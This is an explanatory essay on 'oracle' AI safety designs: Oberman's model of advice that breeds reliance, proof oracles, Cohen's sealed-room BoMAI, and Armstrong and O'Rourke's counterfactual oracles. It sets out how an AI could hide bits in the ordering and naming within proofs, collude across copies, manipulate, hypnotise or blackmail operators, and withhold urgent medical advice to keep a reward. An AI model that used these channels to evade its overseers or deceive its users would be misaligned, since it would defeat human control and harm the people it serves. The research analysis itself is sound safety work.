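This requires a way to check half an answer. The chemist could verify the first five bits by testing all 32 compounds in the group, but that search would find the one that works, leaving the second oracle with nothing to add. If she can mix the compounds and test the mixture, one test confirms the group and the second oracle's answer needs only one more. For a safe with 1,024 possible combinations, half the combination opens nothing and so cannot be checked, which means the rule forbids the question. In some fields a program can do the checking, as it can for formal proofs. In others checking is slow, and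 a foundation that must wait a year to judge each recommendation will need ten years to get ten.

A single yes-or-no oracle creates the same problem if people ask it enough questions. Twenty answers can form 1,048,576 different sequences, so the earlier limit no longer rules out the oracle making a one-in-a-million disaster certain. In principle, someone could obtain an entire computer program by asking whether each bit is 1. Operators can refuse to ask such questions, but they would find it harder to notice a plan spread across hundreds of ordinary answers about which supplier to use or which machine to repair.

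Confining the reward to one episode is supposed to remove the oracle's motive for such a plan, but not its capacity for one. Training might not produce an oracle with so narrow a motive. In the discussion under *Contest*, one contributor compared an oracle that cares only about its own reward with one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies. The two might behave almost identically on all the training examples, but only the second would cooperate on a divided message. Armstrong's rules therefore generally barred entrants from using several oracles on one problem, and required anyone who wanted to do so to justify it.

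The older check of asking several oracles the same question avoids the problem with divided messages, because requiring the oracles to agree does not lengthen the list of possible answers. But when an entrant proposed this check for mathematical problems, a reader objected that dishonest oracles might also agree if there is one most profitable lie, just as there is one true answer.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models mathematically how influence builds up over a series of answers. He measures influence by ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. With ε = 0.2, the person does what the AI recommends a fifth of the time and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. In each round the AI can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that encourages reliance. The AI's reward is the person's approval, and people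 who rely on the AI more approve of it more.

In Oberman's numerical example, encouraging reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. Starting from ε = 0, it also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units in every later round of the session, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the later gains from encouraging reliance in the first round total 0.097, so the AI just answers the question. In a 16-round session, they total 0.102, and encouraging reliance becomes worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, so the 16-round threshold is not an estimate for any real system. The example shows that operators can change how an AI behaves by letting the session run slightly longer, even if its reward stays the same.

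Checking each answer separately would not reveal the increase in reliance. A message can make a person rely more on the AI without visibly affecting that round's decision, by recommending what they were already going to do. Oberman proves that a limit on influence cannot bound the eventual loss if it is verified only once, when people start using the system, and doesn't account for how far ahead the AI looks.

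He examines two remedies. The first is to cap ε in a way the AI's messages cannot change. This limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it restricts good advice as much as bad. The second is to reset the relationship after a short enough session. The AI then gains nothing by encouraging reliance, but it also forgets the person's earlier questions. Neither remedy reverses decisions people have already made on the AI's advice or restores skills they have stopped practising.

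Oberman's proof that greater reliance never weakens the AI assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person might do, which is realistic for a system that writes free text. A short list of permitted answers can break that assumption. He imagines an AI that can only recommend B but would get more reward if the person did A. The more the person relies on it, the less reward it can get. Operators could use this effect to weaken the oracle only if they knew what it was rewarded for, and then they would have little need for the list.

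## Answers that a machine can check: the proof oracle

An oracle limited to a short list of answers can still pick a false one. If the question is mathematical, the oracle's operators can prevent this by accepting only answers with a proof that a computer has checked. In a proof oracle, people write a statement S in a formal language, whose rules are precise enough for a program to apply. The AI searches for a proof of S. A small program called a checker then checks whether each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule. People see "proved" if every line passes and the last one is S, and "not proved" otherwise.

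The design relies on answers being much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for a factor of 8,051 by trying primes in order has to test 22 of them before reaching 83, but a single multiplication, 83 × 97, confirms the answer. The checker can therefore be far simpler than the AI, and people can trust its verdict without trusting the AI.

Yudkowsky develops this design in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* through a dialogue between Alice, who wants an AI that safely answers questions, and Bob, who looks for flaws. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits, but Bob still fears that those answers could steer the future towards a hostile AI. Alice finally restricts it to proving predetermined theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms that supports almost all ordinary mathematics. The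 proofs go into a verifier that outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work, but complains that it is now useless.

The thermite prevents anyone from using the verifier again. The verifier is the only thing outside the box that reads everything the AI writes, so a hidden instruction could have corrupted it.

"Proved" means that S follows from the axioms, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. "Not proved" could mean that S is false, that the axioms don't settle it, that the proof was too hard to find, or that the AI found a proof and withheld it. The AI therefore can't assert a falsehood, though it can withhold a truth. If people submit 20 statements and the AI can prove ten of them, it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers, compared with more than a million for an ordinary yes-or-no oracle. The AI still has some influence, because if engineers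 abandon every design that isn't proved safe, it can choose which designs survive.

### What "proved" leaves open

The checker confirms the statement that people wrote, which may differ from the one they meant. In Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The claim that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n looks false, but Lean accepts a proof of it, with n = 0. "Every reactor that meets these six conditions is safe" is also provable if no reactor could meet all six, because any claim about every member of an empty group is true.

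Sarma and Hay describe similar traps in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. They study computer algebra systems, programs that solve equations and integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. One program gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). If the user sets n = −1, the formula divides by zero, although the correct answer is ln x. In another example, the program simplifies a fraction before solving an equation and reports x = 1 as a solution, even though the original expression is undefined there. Sarma and Hay worry that a very capable AI could exploit systematic errors like these. One remedy is to build the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which proves every simplification correct. But that would mean redoing much of the hundreds of person-years of work that went into existing algebra systems.

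The checker may have bugs. An AI that searches for any text that makes the checker print "proved" will succeed by finding either a proof or a bug. Keeping the checker small helps, and so does using several written by different people, because a false proof would then have to pass them all. Anthropic used several checkers in November 2026 on a claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be computed efficiently. The proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, though no comprehensive review by human mathematicians was publicly documented. Even perfect checkers establish only that the statement follows from the axioms, and if the axioms contradicted one another, every statement would follow.

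A true theorem can also do harm. Cryptography protects bank transfers because nobody knows a fast way to break it. Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Anthropic had spent $100,000 using its Claude Mythos Preview model to discover cryptographic weaknesses. Suppose a proof oracle printed "proved" beside the statement that a computer can break a common cipher within a day. Even if nobody saw the proof, banks would have to replace the cipher, and criminals would learn that a method exists and is worth looking for.

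People sometimes react to less information than one reliable bit. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result because of a rumour that an AI had proved one of the biggest conjectures in their field.

### One bit or the whole proof

Many theorems have a great many valid proofs. If the AI can write any of 2ⁿ valid proofs of S, and people read the one it picks, it can send them n bits of its choosing. The checker accepts all of these proofs, so it doesn't limit the message.

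A proof might use 20 lemmas, or intermediate results, that don't depend on one another. The AI can put them in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so its choice of order can carry about 61 bits, enough to spell a 12-letter message without changing the mathematics. It can also convey information by choosing the names of variables, adding unnecessary steps or taking a different route to the same theorem.

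Operators could pass the proof through a program that renames the variables, deletes unused steps and sorts the lemmas by a fixed rule. This would remove the 61 bits but not the choice between different arguments. They could also require the shortest proof, which would leave almost no choice, but the checker cannot tell whether a shorter one exists. Releasing only the verdict avoids the problem, but people would lose whatever they might have learned from the argument.

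OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, shows how large such a proof can be. In October 2026 the company announced that a model had proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, which is half of a famous open problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the right problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand.

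The physicists therefore relied on the machine to check the logic and on themselves to check the meaning of the statement, which is how a proof oracle is meant to be used. But they released far more than one bit. If the model had a free choice between two ways of writing each line, a million lines could carry a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, roughly the length of a short novel. The calculation shows only how much could have been hidden, and nobody has reported any hidden message in the code.

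A written explanation gives an AI even more freedom, because the checker doesn't process it. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for its solution to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that no machine had checked.

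### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Human experts often need months or years to review a major result, so machine checking would be especially valuable for a release this large.

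Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, or roughly 156 of the 372 families if each has one main result. The rest relied on written arguments alone. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science results and related work, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share was still about 42% in late November.

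In some areas, few results had been formally verified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one formally verified. Formal proofs of related work on some topics have since appeared. The October collection included a claim that a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. Root.cz reports that on 24 November OpenAI claimed this exponent is also the lowest possible and supplied a Lean proof of its main claims.

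People found errors within a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Lean would have rejected that step in a formal version of the argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, since hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he was mainly concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which were the majority.

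The formalised results also needed human checking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted on 10 October, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean's certificates would still be valid if a formal statement had left out a difficult case.

It is also unclear whether people chose all the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians were right, the model was choosing which truths to present as well as proving them.

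Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems is closer to the proof oracle. Reviewers examine each problem before accepting it, and a program then verifies the submitted solutions. But the organisers prefer problems with a known informal solution. This makes the problem statements easier to review, though we learn less from the answers.

### Which questions are worth a proof

Most questions people care about have no formal statement. A health ministry cannot derive the best policy for reducing malaria deaths from the axioms of set theory. Yudkowsky thinks the restriction is severe even for mathematical research on AI safety. In his dialogue, Bob estimates that such an oracle could have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but his own institute's work only a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well.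 Bob answers that this would give it a rich output channel and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

Alice's example of a useful question was whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had obtained a proof with AI, and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, says that researchers had since verified it. It also quotes the mathematician Ana Caraiani, who stresses that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as what is true. They could not have learned why from a one-bit oracle. The Yang-Mills result had limited practical value because physicists already trusted the theory. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, told Mint that the proof was an important milestone but was unlikely to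 change how physicists work.

Supporters of formal verification reply that many valuable questions are about machines, which people can specify exactly. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* describes the commercial hope that AI could guarantee that a chip, or the software in an aircraft or nuclear power station, behaves as specified. Companies already use formal proofs for some critical software and hardware, and Sarma and Hay suggest using mathematical oracles to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains that even the question of whether a program ever stops can be put formally, by asking for a proof that the program halts after some number N of steps.

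For this kind of work, one bit may be all that people need. Suppose engineers write a program to control a reactor's cooling valve and want to know whether it opens the valve whenever the temperature reading passes 300 degrees. If the oracle prints "proved", they can install the program without reading the proof. This is a good answer to the charge that a proof oracle would be useless, although the oracle doesn't help with the malaria question or with choosing which reactor to build.

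The engineers lose much of this protection if they also ask the AI to write the program. The code is then a second output, far longer than one bit, and the proof restricts only the behaviour the specification covers. A program that always opens the valve on time might also send the station's data to a stranger. Even when people write every line themselves, the theorem is about the temperature reading, so it doesn't cover a reactor whose thermometer has failed.

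## The sealed room: an agent whose reward ends when the door opens

No program can check whether a research plan is good, so a person has to read and judge it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in which an AI may write almost anything to that person but collects all its reward before the person can act on it. The AI is "myopic" because it counts only the reward of the current episode.

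A computer and a human operator share a sealed room with one door. The computer prints a message on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of turns. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the system enters a reward of 0 for every remaining turn before unlocking it. For example, if the operator gives 0.9 on each of the first six turns of a ten-turn episode and then leaves, the total reward is 5.4. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

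The room is meant to solve a problem with ordinary reward maximisers, which have a reason to seek power. An AI that seized control of its own reward, and stopped people from interfering, would earn more than it could by doing any task. Cohen and colleagues argue in four steps that BoMAI has no such reason:

1. BoMAI chooses its messages only to raise the reward of the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
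3. By then the operator has already given all of that episode's rewards.
4. Changing the outside world in any particular way therefore cannot raise the reward that BoMAI is trying to raise.

The argument that BoMAI has no incentive to influence the outside world depends on a boundary in space coinciding with a boundary in time. The walls contain BoMAI's influence for as long as it can earn reward, and the reward ends before the door opens. If a hidden radio link worked while the door was shut, BoMAI could hire someone outside to rewire the room and raise its reward within the same episode. If the operator could go home, think about the answer and send in a score the next day, BoMAI would gain by influencing what happened at his home.

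The walls therefore have to be very good, and an appendix to the paper describes a design for them. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between successive boxes and a Faraday cage around the outside. He types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this, and they rate the operator's job as much safer than a coal miner's. They also consider whether he could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, but note that a human body blocks only about one every few years.

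Cohen had posted an early version online for criticism, as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). One commenter would not trust any such box to hold a superintelligent AI, and argued that BoMAI would always take the easiest path to a high reward. If the operator were easy to manipulate, BoMAI would manipulate him, and if the designers made that harder, it would have more reason to attack the walls. Cohen agreed that the design would be unsafe if the box were not secure. The four steps therefore still require physical containment, because the second step assumes it.

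### How BoMAI plans and learns

BoMAI starts with a very large collection of world-models. Each is a program that takes the messages BoMAI might print and gives probabilities for the operator's replies and rewards. BoMAI gives every model a starting weight, its prior, and after each reply it shifts weight towards the models that predicted the reply well. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable model and works out which messages would earn the most reward if that model were true. If the leading model has a weight of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each, BoMAI plans with only the first.

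An agent that always followed its best current plan might never discover a better one. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, therefore chooses the messages. BoMAI estimates how much it would learn from such an episode, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves. Its measure is the expected information gain, G, which is how far it expects its beliefs to move. The probability that the mentor takes over is

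p = min(1, η × G),

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose. If η is 0.5 and BoMAI expects a gain of 0.4, the mentor takes over with probability 20%. Once the expected gain has fallen to 0.02, the probability is 1%.

When a commenter asked why BoMAI could not explore by itself, Cohen answered that the clever exploration methods he had considered were unsafe because they made the agent insatiably curious. He said such an agent would have to try killing everyone to make sure this was not "a weird cheat code".

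The first theorem limits how often the mentor takes over from BoMAI. It shows that the squares of the exploration probabilities, summed over all episodes, have a finite expected total, because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. The mentor therefore takes over less and less often, but may never stop being needed. For example, the theorem would allow an exploration probability of 1/n in the nth episode, since the squares add up to about 1.64. The mentor would then take over about 7 times in the first thousand episodes and 14 times in the first million.

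Further theorems show that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for its own plans and for the mentor's behaviour. Since it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, in the long run it earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and speculate that BoMAI would far surpass people, because people don't learn everything their observations could teach them. But the theorem is only about reward. If a mentor's research plans earn an average of 0.6 from the operator, BoMAI will eventually earn at least about 0.6 by writing whatever the operator rewards, which may or may not be better research.

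### A reward stored in silicon

The four steps describe the actual room, but BoMAI plans using its world-model of the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two could differ even on what the reward is. The operator's number ends up in a computer's memory, where somebody could later change it.

BoMAI could learn either of two world-models. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number that a certain memory cell eventually holds. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models predict every observation equally well, so experience gives BoMAI no reason to favour the first. But if BoMAI planned with the second, it might trick the operator so that, after leaving, he started a process that overwrote the cell with a 1. The causal graph of the real room has no path from the outside world to the current reward, but that offers no protection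 if the agent has learned a different graph.

Experience cannot distinguish the two models, so the agent has to rely on its prior. Cohen and colleagues build each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that works in two phases. During an episode, it predicts replies and rewards using only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output predictions. An accurate model can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and compute afterwards what happened there. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

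The prior penalises each cell by multiplying the model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the full formula, which also penalises the machine's internal states.

The safety proof concerns what the paper calls benign world-models, in which the reward matches some real quantity that BoMAI's actions in the current episode cannot influence through the outside world. The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate one. A harsh enough penalty on memory use makes it very likely that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI never picks a model that needs more memory than the perfect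 one. The models it picks also become accurate, so by the assumption they must eventually be benign. The probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0 and the penalty becomes harsher.

The theorem does not specify how small β must be for any given level of safety, and a smaller β makes BoMAI learn more slowly. Suppose the true model needs 100 more cells than a cruder model but assigns twice the probability to every actual reply. It catches up after 100 replies if β = 1/2, but only after 665 if β = 1/100.

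Cohen and colleagues drew their evidence from a public leaderboard of AI agents on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. They found usable results for ten tasks. For each task, they took the agents that scored above the median and picked the neural network with the least memory, judged by the width of its widest layer. They measured a task's size by the number of variables that describe its state. In the four smallest tasks, with two to six variables, the widths ranged from 8 to 64. In the two largest, with 24 variables each, the widths were 400 and 1,600.

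Memory rises with task size, but this is little evidence about the sealed room. The two largest tasks are the same size by this measure, yet their memory differs fourfold. The networks are also just the ones programmers submitted, and smaller ones might have done as well. The assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the room plus the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues had found no data on such nested cases. They offer the ten tasks mainly to show that such an assumption can be tested.

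### What "asymptotically" leaves uncovered

Under the safety theorem, BoMAI will probably stop using dangerous world-models eventually, but neither version of the paper gives a bound on how many episodes that could take. A commenter on the early version pointed out that the theorem allows any finite number of harmful episodes, and even one might be too many. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked how long the wait could be.

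Cohen and colleagues give an informal argument for optimism, which they describe as hand-waving. BoMAI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could reinforce this lesson in early episodes. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for that world.

Dai suggested one way an early episode could go wrong. The best predictor in BoMAI's collection might be a simulated universe whose intelligent inhabitants have realised that something is using their predictions. They could predict the operator accurately for a long time so that BoMAI gives their universe more weight, then send one false prediction that leads BoMAI to print something dangerous. Cohen replied that a program that predicts well and also plans a betrayal should be slower than one that only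 predicts. They were discussing an earlier prior, which penalised computing time. The published prior penalises memory instead, and it excludes such a universe in the long run only if that universe needs more memory than the perfect model.

Nobody can run BoMAI because it would need far too much computation. Its collection of possible worlds has to include every computable one to be sure of containing the true one, so BoMAI would have to simulate our entire world alongside countless others. Planning is also infeasible, since 1,000 possible messages over ten turns give 10³⁰ sequences to compare, before counting the operator's replies. Cohen and colleagues hope BoMAI will be useful in the way that minimax, an exhaustive method for playing games, was useful to the designers of practical game-playing programs. Any practical version would replace the exhaustive search with approximations, and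 Cohen accepts that researchers would have to check whether the safety result still holds under each one.

### The researcher leaves with the plan

Cohen's example of a use for BoMAI is to send in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal. Suppose she questions it for a day, gives the plan a reward of 0.9 and opens the door. She then raises £20 million and tests a new drug on 200 patients. BoMAI's plan determines which drug they receive, but whether they recover or die cannot affect its reward, which was complete before she left.

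BoMAI has no incentive to bring about any particular result outside the room, but it has a large effect there. If it found 1,000 plans that would each earn exactly 0.9, and one of them would kill the patients, it would choose that plan one time in 1,000 if it broke the tie at random, whereas an AI that gained from the deaths would choose it every time. Removing the incentive stops the AI from favouring the fatal plan, whether the design does this by ending the episode, as BoMAI's does, or by rewarding only answers that nobody reads or ignoring influence along certain causal routes, as others do. But BoMAI has no reason to avoid the fatal plan either, so it would choose that plan every time if it read slightly better and would earn 0.91.

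BoMAI has an incentive to convince the researcher, and a correct plan helps it only as far as she can recognise that the plan is correct. A bad plan may well read better than a good one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that people would get answers that look good to a human instead of good answers, and would fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues reply that deceptive answers are not a dangerous kind of failure, so people can experiment until the system works. The researcher tests the plan, learns why it fails and is better able to judge the next one. She can also use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new plan.

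Dai pointed out that BoMAI would choose the counterargument for its persuasiveness too. The researcher would then need a reply to the counterargument and a reply to that, and the number of branches would grow exponentially. Cohen conceded this, but expected people to get better at dismissing bad reasoning with experience. His method works when failures are visible and people survive them. A drug trial with a placebo group and careful monitoring usually meets both conditions, but a plan to release a modified virus might not allow a second attempt.

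BoMAI still has every incentive to influence the operator in the room, because her judgement determines its reward. Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that its best strategy would be something like hypnosis if the episodes and messages were long enough. He worried less about a trance than about a world view that would make the operator give generous rewards and want to convert others. BoMAI would gain nothing if these ideas spread, but they might spread anyway because it had chosen them to be persuasive. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely if nothing was trying to cause one. He proposed a second operator who would watch the first and could end the episode at any sign of manipulation. Dai answered that blocking one form of manipulation after another makes it more likely that people will eventually encounter a catastrophic one, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

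The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make Dai's premise look stronger than it did in 2019, though they did not test whether participants passed their new opinions on to others.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. That would work, but he then couldn't use the research plan.

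Ending the episode when the door opens gives BoMAI an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If he does, BoMAI would still say no, because after a yes he would leave and BoMAI would lose the reward for every remaining turn. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that the operator can score without leaving. Dai also suggested letting the operator enter one reward for the whole episode, which would remove this incentive, and Cohen agreed that this was possible.

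In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues add two variants meant to produce correct answers as well as convincing ones. One puts two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other drops the reward. Instead, at the end of the episode, the operator reads about a possible event and types the probability that it will happen. This forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome, and BoMAI chooses its messages to improve the score it expects. It judges what is likely to happen from a record of past events, which it treats as something its messages cannot change.

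This rewards useful information, but also some shortcuts. Suppose the events are successes of experimental drugs, and 95% of the drugs fail. An operator who knows nothing and always types 50% scores −0.69 on average. If BoMAI tells him to type 5% every time, his average rises to −0.20, though he has learned nothing about any particular drug. Only knowledge about particular drugs can bring the score closer to the maximum of 0. Cohen had noticed a similar problem in an early form of the idea, where a badly chosen score would lead the AI to advise that no treatment would work because "most things don't". The variant still needs the sealed room, because without it BoMAI would gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

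## The counterfactual oracle: rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

BoMAI's operator reads the plan before she scores it, so BoMAI gains reward by persuading her. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle that gains no reward by persuading readers, because it is rewarded only on random occasions when nobody sees its answer and a machine scores it.

They start from a simpler design that fails. If the operators always switched the oracle off, without any reward, before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them. But it would gain nothing by answering correctly either. The random occasions, called erasure events, supply the missing incentive. Suppose an investor wants to know a company's profit next quarter:

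1. The oracle writes a forecast, which stays hidden at first.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event occurs, for example with a probability of 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the investor read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the quarter to end, looks up the profit in a source that the operators chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

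The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether an erasure will occur. Any forecast the investor reads earns 0, so if the oracle knew the investor would read its forecast, it would have no reason to make it accurate.

### Why the best answer is the unread outcome

Write F for the profit and o for the forecast. Let I be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, and let S be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

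R = I × S(F, o).

Take the squared-error score, S = −(F − o)², and let p be the probability of an erasure. Write m and v for the mean and variance of the profit on occasions when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle's expected reward is then

−p × [v + (m − o)²].

The oracle controls only o, so it does best by setting o = m, the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast. The factor p shrinks all the rewards by the same proportion, so it does not change which forecast is best.

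This step requires that m and v do not depend on o. The erasure ensures this, because nobody sees o and so nobody can react to it. The erasure also removes the incentive to give an answer that would get the oracle released. Such an answer is scored as a bad forecast if an erasure occurs, and it earns 0 like any other answer if none occurs.

Other scoring rules give the same result. For any strictly convex function g, one whose graph curves upwards, Armstrong and O'Rourke use

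S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

On average, this is the height at m of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. The line lies below the graph everywhere except at o, so the oracle gets the most by choosing o = m.

If g is also an increasing function, operators can ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract, with 50%, 30% and 20% chances of winning, and g(o) = o². If the oracle names a firm and reports that firm's true chance, the oracle's expected score is 0.25 for the first firm, 0.09 for the second and 0.04 for the third, so it names the first. Operators can also ask many questions at once and add up the scores. Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, this design puts no limit on the length of the answer.

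*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the oracle's answer, which changes what happens. The reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

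0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (forecast).

Take the company with an unread profit of 6. A fully trained oracle forecasts 6, people read this, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. To be correct after its announcement, a forecast x would have to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. The same arithmetic for two larger companies shows how the gap grows:

| Unread profit, which the oracle forecasts | Actual profit once people read the forecast | Self-consistent forecast |
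|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The network learned only from erasures. Its mean squared error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on forecasts that people read. Under the formula, when people read a forecast, even a perfect counterfactual oracle misses the actual profit by 30% of what the profit would have been if nobody had read it. Its mean squared error on read forecasts is therefore about 19 across the 26 companies.

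This experiment shows what the oracle's answers mean, but it does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network could only assign a number to each company. It could not plan or write a persuasive message.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards the gap as a basic flaw. The forecast assumes that nobody will read it, which is false once the investor does. If the profit depends on what investors believe, the answer then "describes the wrong world". An investor who knew the formula could calculate 7.8 from the forecast of 6, but real investors rarely know how strongly a market will react. How much the gap matters depends on the question. Some designs instead score forecasts that people do read.

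### The price of rare erasures

If 1% of answers are erased, operators get one scored answer per hundred questions on average. A bank that asked one question every working day would collect two or three scored answers a year. The learning curves in the experiment count only the erased episodes, so they leave out this wait. A network that needed 1,000 scored answers would need about 100,000 questions, and people would read 99% of its answers while it was still learning. Erasing one answer in ten would speed up learning tenfold, but one question in ten would go unanswered.

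Rare erasures also require a more reliable shutdown. Suppose a manipulative answer lowers the oracle's score by 1 point when an erasure occurs. When people read the answer, there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the shutdown fails and the oracle receives 100 points. With erasures 1% of the time, manipulation loses 0.01 points on average and gains about 0.02, so the oracle scores higher by manipulating. With erasures 10% of the time, it loses 0.1 and still gains only about 0.02. If the shutdown never failed, the erasure rate would not affect the oracle's choice.

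In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to accept this drawback. Developers usually collect training data before they release a system, and the world may change in between. The system may also learn patterns that hold only in the training data. Christiano suggests scoring a random sample of the questions people actually ask, chosen after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which questions will be chosen, the scored questions cannot differ noticeably from the rest. He expects most applications to need less than this, but finds it reassuring that a robust method exists that takes fairly few resources.

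The guarantee is weaker for rare events. Suppose the oracle gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, and operators score 1% of answers. On average, they would score a dangerous answer only once in a million questions, and people would read about 99 other dangerous answers before then.

### Predicting without a reward, or without real erasures

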